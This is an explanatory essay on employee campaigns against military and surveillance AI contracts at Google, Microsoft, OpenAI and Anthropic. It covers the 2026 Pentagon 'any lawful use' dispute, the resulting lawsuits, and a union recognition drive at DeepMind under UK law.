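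| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Drop the cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins at two offices, nine arrests | Fired about 50 people | The contract continued |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Petition, disrupted events, an encampment, an office sit-in | Dismissed protesters, then cut some services to one unit | The unit lost those services; other contracts continued |

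#### Headsets for the Army

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for American soldiers. The headset overlays maps and other information on the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it to increase soldiers' "lethality". In February 2019 employees published a letter objecting that engineers who had joined Microsoft to work on HoloLens were now building a weapon. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments.

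About 50 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 staff signed the letter. The company had sold software to the military for decades and had publicly defended doing so four months earlier, so it had more to lose by retreating than Google did by dropping Maven. It had told staff with ethical objections that they could ask to move to other projects. In Hirschman's terms, that is an offer of exit within the company. It respects individual consciences, but it also removes the people most likely to argue against a project.

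In 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets from Microsoft in a deal worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Soldiers testing them then reported headaches and nausea, and Congress cut the funding. Microsoft gave up its leading role in the programme to Anduril in 2025, but mainly because the headsets did not work well enough.

#### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Opponents feared that the military would use the services against Palestinians, while Google said the work was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids either company to shut down its services or deny them to particular government bodies. Google would therefore have had to break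 the contract to leave Nimbus, whereas it could leave Maven by waiting nine months for that contract to expire.

On 16 April 2024, Google staff in the No Tech for Apartheid campaign occupied the company's offices in New York and its cloud chief's office in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

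Dissent was much less of a threat to Google by then. The company had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, so ordinary engineers had more reason to worry about losing their jobs. Only a few dozen people took part in the sit-ins, so Google could easily dismiss them all.

The argument inside Google continued on a smaller scale. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Breese that in 2025 she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting and a senior manager refused. She left Google in 2026.

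#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Another staff campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, takes its name from Microsoft's cloud service. Its members interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in April 2025 and a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a developers' conference in May. Microsoft dismissed several of them. In May the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

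On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced a new review nine days later. Protesters then camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four more employees. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

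The press investigation seems to have mattered more than the protests at headquarters, because Microsoft had ordered the review before the encampment began and Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. The campaign may still have helped by making the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore. Some staff probably helped the journalists, who drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company.

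Microsoft could also act without adopting a new policy, because its terms of service already banned the mass surveillance of civilians. It could present the decision as enforcing those terms against one customer. The effect on the surveillance is doubtful, since the Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### When American law protects such protests

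American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason the law does not forbid, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government. Workers' main protection is the National Labor Relations Act, which bars employers from punishing employees, unionized or not, for acting together for "mutual aid or protection". In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company had broken the law by firing machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop.

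Protests against military contracts are less clearly protected by the National Labor Relations Act, because staff are objecting to how a customer will use the product. In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the Act protects workers who campaign on political questions that affect them as employees, but that some causes are too remote from their jobs. Engineers can argue that having to build a weapon is a working condition. In 2021 the labour board's acting general counsel backed a similar argument on behalf of Google employees who had lost their jobs after opposing work for the US border agency. Google settled before the board ruled, so the question remains open.

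Workers can also lose protection because of the tactics they use. In *Fansteel* (1939) the Court let a company dismiss strikers who had seized its plant. The board sometimes protects short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises, but people who occupy an executive's office and refuse to leave have a weak case. Former Google employees complained to the board after the Nimbus sit-ins, and those who had stayed out of the occupied offices probably had stronger claims.

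Even writing a letter carries some risk. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Staff are therefore safer if they object to being assigned to a military project than if they say only that the company's product is immoral. Some states add protections. California, for example, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, though this is more likely to help someone who attends a rally outside working hours than someone who disrupts a meeting at work.

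### Would another supplier have done the work anyway?

Chris Lynch, who then ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the military would use AI whether or not any particular company worked on Maven. He thought the only question was which technologists would build it. After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over. If Lynch was right, Google's staff changed little beyond which company held the contract.

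But Lynch also warned that without the industry's best engineers the Pentagon would get a "far less capable product", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusing makes no difference. A refusal matters more when the company is further ahead of the next one willing to do the job, and when the replacement takes longer to catch up. In 2018 few companies could match Google at image recognition. The gap is smaller when several companies sell similar models, and the Pentagon has an interest in keeping it small. In 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that he wanted all the leading AI companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy", Fortune (2026) reported.

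Nobody seems to have measured how long Google's withdrawal delayed Maven. Kraus reports a LinkedIn post in which a member of Maven's team claimed that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone footage. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the team member had a stake in the project and Maven's software had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the dispute.

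If the delay was real, it could have caused deaths as well as prevented them. More accurate software might help an analyst notice a child near a target, but faster software also allows more strikes. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. People who disagree about whether that increase is good will also disagree about whether a year's delay would have been worthwhile.

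The protest also affected how the Pentagon presented its plans. The department had "stumbled unprepared" into an argument over military AI, according to an internal memo from June 2018 quoted by the Center for Public Integrity. The department ordered a review of AI ethics, gave its new AI centre disaster relief as a first mission, and postponed a plan to tell weapons engineers more plainly that its rules did not ban autonomous weapons. In 2020 it adopted ethical principles for AI. The department took these steps in response to the fear of losing engineers, but they were easier to take than limiting what the military could build.

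Google's withdrawal also helped Palantir, whose business with the Pentagon had been fading. One member of Maven's team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". When the company with the most reluctant staff drops out, the work tends to go to one whose staff object less, so future projects may face less internal criticism.

Some protesters would say that none of this settles what they should do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that a keener chemist will take it if he refuses. Williams thought that George's own commitments mattered, even if refusing led to worse results. The Maven petition similarly said that Google could not outsource moral responsibility to third parties. This gives an engineer a good reason to refuse the work, though it is a weaker reason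 to think that refusing will restrain an army.

### How an optimistic study has fared

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed campaigns from the previous six years. Besides Maven, the successes he cited included a boycott by 50 researchers, after which KAIST, a South Korean university, said it would not work on autonomous weapons. He attributed such successes to a shared professional culture and the shortage of people with AI skills. He expected most of the conditions that gave AI staff this power to last, which was a reasonable view in early 2020.

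Belfield's boldest argument was that staff had a veto. Leading American AI companies were not building autonomous weapons, and he suggested that they could start only if the government, the companies' managers and their employees all agreed. Google's decision in 2025 is strong evidence against this. Employees could make military work difficult, but managers could accept the difficulty and go ahead without their consent.

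The conditions he identified have held up better than his forecast. He argued that Google was more exposed to public opinion than Palantir because it relied on consumers. Cloud computing, which Google sells largely to companies and governments, grew from about 4 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2018 to about 12 per cent in 2024. He also warned that the supply of AI talent might catch up with demand. Companies still compete fiercely for a few leading researchers, but ordinary engineers, thousands of whom signed the Maven petition, have become easier to replace.

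Belfield also saw that the AI community might become less united, and that those who favoured working with the military might be the more cohesive side. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry with China have since strengthened that side's case. An engineer may oppose drone strikes in Somalia and still want Ukraine to have good targeting software.

He also counted company mailing lists and chat rooms among the activists' main assets, but the employer owned these. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer who resigned over Maven says that Google afterwards closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, some employees did not know that colleagues had written a letter against it.

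## Why did staff opposition not stop the 2026 Pentagon deals?

The Maven protest of 2018 concerned one small contract at one company. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted all the leading American AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI objected, and both companies signed anyway. Anthropic refused, but its chief executive led the resistance.

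### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without human control. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

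In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. For instance, an agency that lawfully buys bulk records of people's movements could use AI to turn them into a profile of each person.

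When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

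The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. The Pentagon's own actions make its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Days earlier Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

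### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government.

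In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. Lin said that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

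In the Washington case, however, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions, and the unresolved dispute over them, could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

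On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won under one law and lost under the other, so it remains shut out of some defence work. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using the company's products.

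### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the contract protected the same two red lines, though some outside analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. After an outcry from staff and users, Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The protests therefore improved the contract but didn't stop it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal in March.

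News of Google's classified agreement broke on 27 April. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

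A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was proud to support national security and remained committed to the consensus against those uses, according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Google depends on the military to honor that commitment, because it may never learn how its models are used on a classified network. Anthropic also depended on its customer, since it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use. But its contract made its limits binding, so it could have acted on a breach if it had found out about one.

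### Letters, a court brief and resignations

Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter during the February dispute. They asked their leaders to stand together in refusing what Anthropic had refused. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. Like a conditional pledge, the letter was meant to overcome the fear of acting alone. But the employees could not commit their companies, and OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal while the letter was still collecting signatures.

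In March, employees of both companies filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in its lawsuits. Although they worked for Anthropic's competitors, they argued that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate. The signatories included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models.

In April more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject all classified work. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories said that refusing such work was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with harmful uses. Their demand went further than Anthropic's position, since Anthropic had done classified work for years and wanted to continue. Some signed even though they thought the demand too broad, because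 they preferred it to having no limit.

Very few people left. TechRadar's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, resigned in June and wrote to colleagues that management had lost its moral compass.

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had tried to raise Google's Israeli contract at a team meeting, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public. She remained employed until October, using sick leave and holiday. When she resigned, she urged her colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to do more good than harm. Her protest let her stop contributing to the company, but the absence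 of one engineer has very little effect on Google.

### A plan built around one person

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to find someone whose absence would hurt Google a great deal. His *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives an unusually full account of an internal campaign, but readers cannot check all of it because he mostly leaves out what people told him in private.

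Turner began in January 2026, after federal officers killed two people during immigration operations. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and Turner thought its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes too. He doubted Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he considered organising ten of them before settling on Dean.

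He also worried that a company could break up a larger group. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Suppose the threat collapses if any one of five people takes the money. If each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33 per cent. The problem is smaller if losing even one of them would hurt the company badly and each is willing to leave on their own, but few people are willing to do that.

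Dean seemed a promising choice because he had criticised immigration enforcement in public and, in 2018, had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When Turner wrote to him in February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

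By then the Pentagon had given Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner had widened his campaign to stop Google from signing a similar deal. He posted arguments in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and messaged them privately. In a day or two, he and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the red lines. Turner also encouraged Dean to sign the court brief and recruited 8 of its 18 signatories from DeepMind.

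Turner had less success outside the company. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, to organise a statement. Russell told the audience that his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would probably poll its members on supporting Anthropic. Turner writes that no poll took place and no statement appeared.

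#### The proposal

Turner expected Pichai to deflect a general complaint with vague promises, so he used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Dean could put to Pichai. It proposed two standards for the use of Google's AI. The first would bar the AI from selecting and attacking targets without appropriate human control over each attack, but left room for missile defence. The second would bar anyone from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check that customers complied.

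A seven-person body, appointed by the chief scientist, would review military contracts. It could only advise and delay a deal by at most ten days. Two of its seats would go to the cloud division, which sells the contracts. If Google's leaders overruled the body, the decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. The leaders could not abolish the body without giving notice and listing any unresolved breaches. Turner wanted to make it hard for Google to drop these rules as quietly as it had dropped its 2018 weapons pledge.

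The plan stalled at the lunch on 17 March, when Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to subordinates, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Turner explained that Google might sign before then and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He got no reply. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal.

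#### Was he right about irreplaceable people?

Turner's campaign did have some effect on the Pentagon, but at most it delayed Google's deal. The New York Times reported in March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven, and feared that it might sign and later back out. The researchers' signatures on the court brief had added to their concern.

Turner infers from the final contract, which gave the objectors nothing binding, that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible, but Dean might instead have pressed Pichai hard in private and lost. In that case Turner's theory failed, whereas if Turner is right, the theory was never tested, because the one person with enough leverage did not use it.

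Dean left Google in August 2026 with three other leading researchers to found a start-up. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep them, which supports Turner's view that Google badly wanted to keep Dean. Dean said the reason was the fun and freedom of a start-up, and no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon. Turner nevertheless added a note welcoming the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge. The classified contract remained in place after Dean left, as one would expect, because a resignation puts pressure on a company mainly while the company can still prevent it.

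### Why the companies signed anyway

Trump and Hegseth had made refusing much more expensive than in 2018. Leaving Maven had cost Google one contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that its designation could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Google also had more government business to lose, and it was fighting the Justice Department over its alleged monopolies. Turner warned senior colleagues in March that Google would give in for these reasons.

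But fear of the government cannot be the whole explanation. Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before the ultimatum, and press reports in February said it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified military work. Judge Lin had blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic a month before Google signed, although the appeals court had let the other designation stand. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic and then accepted the Pentagon's terms itself. It was evidently willing to oppose the administration in court, so it may not have minded the terms.

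The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic so at the February meeting, and Michael later listed eight companies that had accepted "all lawful use", including Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and turned to Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon could therefore do without Anthropic, but that doesn't explain why Google had to sign, since Google could have left the work to its rivals, as it did with Maven.

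Staff had little to threaten Google with. None of the letters committed their signatories to stop work, and the petition to Dean said that they loved working at Google. The 600 people who wrote to Pichai made up about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's workforce, compared with the 5 per cent who signed the Maven petition. When Turner published his account in the summer, he knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left over the deal. Nolan also thought the employees had limited leverage. The Pentagon seems to have taken the risk of another staff revolt more seriously than Google's leaders did.

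Those leaders also disagreed with the protesters. Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He also said that the company's principles had not changed and had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Turner objects that this leaves out the 2018 list of forbidden applications, which Hassabis had helped to remove. Without that list, the company promises only to weigh each case, which commits it to very little.

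Google still turned down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers could see what that project was for, but under a contract for any lawful purpose, nobody has to tell them what the military is doing with the model, so they may have nothing to review.

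Anthropic is the most useful comparison, because it faced the same competitors and much harsher government pressure, and still refused. Its leaders thought that giving way would betray the purpose they had founded the company for. The comparison is imperfect, because Google was larger and had more kinds of government business at stake, but it suggests that leaders' beliefs mattered more than pressure or competition. To stop a deal that leaders sincerely favour, staff need to make a threat large enough to change the company's calculations, and Google's staff never did. Anthropic's refusal does not show that staff can do this, because its leaders did not need persuading.

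### Should engineers decide what an army may do?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. The same objection applies to their employees, who are also unelected.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, makes a more careful version of the argument. It agrees with Lin that courts must be able to review national security decisions, and it accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael supplied the best evidence for this worry. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would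 have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander facing an attack might not have time to make that call.

But Anthropic had not hidden its limits, and the Pentagon had accepted them when it first bought Claude. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. A government that can buy elsewhere keeps its power to decide and loses only the ability to make a particular company take part.

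The executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and they often do so in secret. Turner pointed to American strikes on boats near Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people by February. The Pentagon insisted that the strikes were legal, while independent experts thought some of them might be war crimes. Congress, which is also elected, has passed no law on most of the disputed uses. Turner's proposal let Google retire its standards if Congress passed substantial legislation on the same subjects.

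The democratic objection is stronger against Turner's plan than against an individual resignation like Liguori's, which took no decision away from voters. Turner wanted one scientist, Dean, to use the threat of leaving to set limits on what the military could buy from Google and to choose who would oversee those limits. Voters could not remove Dean, and another chief scientist might use the same power to block something most people want, such as help for Ukraine.

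If staff at every capable company did this at once, they would decide what the military could have. The government could still invoke the Defense Production Act, though it is unclear whether that law can force a company to remove a model's safeguards. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but didn't, so no court has ruled on that question.

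## Can a union at an AI lab bargain over what the lab builds?

The Google employees who signed letters against the Pentagon deal had not committed to any action if the company ignored them. Some of their colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, want more lasting pressure and are trying to win recognition for a union. It would be the first at a frontier AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). British law can force Google to negotiate with a union, but only over pay, hours and holidays. These employees mainly want to negotiate over who uses their models and for what.

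### A vote of members, then a legal application

*Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that WIRED traced the union drive at DeepMind to February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Staff joined the tech branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which also represents postal and telephone workers. In spring 2026, around the time Google's classified Pentagon contract became public, the CWU asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98 per cent said yes. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) dates the vote to April, but the union's own release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (CWU, 2026), dates it to early May.

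The 98 per cent was a share of the CWU's members at DeepMind, not of all the staff, although many headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Neither the union's release nor the press reports give the number of members or the turnout. If 200 people had voted in a workforce of 1,000, for example, 98 per cent of them would be about a fifth of the staff. Google correctly told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize".

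In early May, the CWU and Unite, a large general union, wrote to Google asking it to recognise them as joint representatives. Google had ten working days to answer. It refused, but offered talks through ACAS, a state-funded service that helps employers and unions settle disputes. The offer opened a period of 20 working days for talks and so delayed any legal process, according to a Reuters report (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

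The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left the talks to its personnel and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union.

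By early December there was no public sign that the committee had accepted the application or set a date for a ballot. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described the vote as upcoming, and the organisers expect it within months.

### How a British union wins recognition

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can use the statutory procedure, which Parliament made much easier in 2026. The committee appoints a panel of three for each case, including one person who has represented employers and one who has represented workers.

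To start the recognition process, the union needs to show that at least 10 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit are members. Until April 2026 it also had to show, usually with a petition, that most of the unit would probably support recognition. The government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* confirms that this test no longer applies. Ministers can now lower the membership threshold to as little as 2 per cent, according to *Trade union rights*, a guide by the law firm Thompsons.

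Google has five working days to challenge the application. It must also give the committee a list of the workers in the unit, with their job categories. The committee can compare this with the union's membership list, and it keeps both lists confidential, so Google does not learn who has joined. *When the union applies for statutory recognition*, the government's guide for employers, says to expect a reply from the committee within ten working days. An application made on 12 November would be due a reply in late November, but the panel can extend most of its deadlines. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) says most applications pass this stage.

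The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier joint application by the same two unions concerning Google UK, which may be an obstacle. A union cannot apply again for substantially the same group within three years of the committee accepting its application. If the committee accepted the earlier application and it covered much the same people, Google could argue that the unions have applied again too soon.

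The two sides then try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the committee decides if they cannot. Reports already differ on its size at DeepMind. WIRED gave roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the whole London office. The difference may come from staff whose jobs fall outside the proposed unit. Disputes over the unit can hold up a case for weeks. Wiki Workers United, a union of staff at the foundation that runs Wikipedia, says in *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) that it took its own case to the committee because the two sides could not agree on whether to include managers.

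If more than half of the unit are union members, the committee can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it holds a ballot, and the union needs a simple majority of the votes cast. Anyone Google hires after the committee receives the application has no vote, so the company cannot reduce the union's share of the vote by recruiting.

Before April 2026 the union also needed the votes of at least 40 per cent of everyone in the unit, or 480 of the 1,200 staff. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half of the staff would vote. If 601 did, 301 votes would now be enough, which is a quarter of the unit. The change makes recognition easier to win, but a union that only a quarter of the staff voted for would have trouble organising a convincing strike. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, also doubts how effective recognition will be where few workers are members.

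If the unions lost, the three-year rule would keep them from trying again until late 2029. A contested case can also take a long time. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple store in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

#### A right to enter the building

Since 30 October 2026, British unions have had a legal right to meet and recruit workers on an employer's premises or online, even if the employer doesn't recognise the union. Employers must let the union use existing rooms and may not record the meetings or send a representative, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Stan reports that an employer that keeps refusing access can be fined up to £500,000.

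Google signed an access agreement almost at once, but with a different union, Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other professionals. Prospect announced on 2 November that it could hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices, including its London headquarters at King's Cross. Google said it had signed to comply with the new law (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect hopes to recruit enough of Google's roughly 7,000 British staff to seek recognition itself, and it wants a say in how Google rolls out AI to its own workforce.

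Access helps a union find members, but it does not oblige the company to negotiate about anything. Having several unions at Google could also cause trouble later. If an employer agrees to recognise one union for a group of workers, that generally blocks applications from others, so a company facing two unions has some freedom to choose the one it finds easier to deal with. Google's agreement with Prospect does not include recognition.

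### What Google would have to discuss

According to the committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, a union that wins recognition through this procedure can bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and the employer must consult it about training. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the committee sets a procedure that the courts can enforce. Google would have to attend the meetings and negotiate, but would not have to agree to anything.

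Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's management now cites this limit to argue that staff could not use union recognition to negotiate over contracts and technologies. Management is right about the law. It covers fewer subjects than American law, which also requires employers to bargain over working conditions, but American law would not let engineers bargain over a company's choice of customers either.

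The limit also affects what a union can find out. British employers have to give a recognised union information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects it bargains over. A union at DeepMind could probably obtain salary data, but it would have no similar right to see the Pentagon contract.

The procedure is much better suited to an earlier campaign for recognition across Google UK, which Unite and the CWU began together in 2024. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists its causes as the mass layoffs of 2023, later reorganisations, and complaints about pay and performance reviews. Bargaining over pay would have addressed at least some of these. At DeepMind, the union would have a legal right to negotiate over the parts of the job that its members complain about least. Staff there have less need of such bargaining because, according to Steinhorn, the lab has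 had no layoffs for years.

Google could still agree to discuss ethics voluntarily, and a recognised union would have more chances to ask, because managers would have to meet it regularly. The union might accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse military work. But in Britain a collective agreement normally does not bind the employer in law unless it says so in writing. Courts will enforce the parts that become terms of each worker's own contract. That works much better for a rule about a worker's duties than for a promise about which governments Google will sell to.

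### What the staff are asking for

The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, and to restore the 2018 pledge it dropped in 2025. These demands are separate because the pledge still allowed some military work. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly (*Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*) that even administrative uses of AI made what the employee called Israel's genocide of Palestinians cheaper and more efficient. On that view, restoring the pledge would not be enough.

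Ending all military use is also the demand that would cost Google most. The company would have to give up its Pentagon contract and, if reports of the terms are right, break its cloud contract with Israel. The union would make this demand to the British employer, which has about 1,000 staff, but Google's cloud division sells the contracts and Google's leaders in California approve them.

The staff also want an independent body to oversee ethics. Google could accept this more easily, since it would not have to cancel anything. The body's power would depend on who appointed its members, whether it could see classified work, and whether it could stop a contract or only comment on it. Staff may also disagree about the appointments. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI, then dissolved it just over a week later after thousands of employees objected to one of its members.

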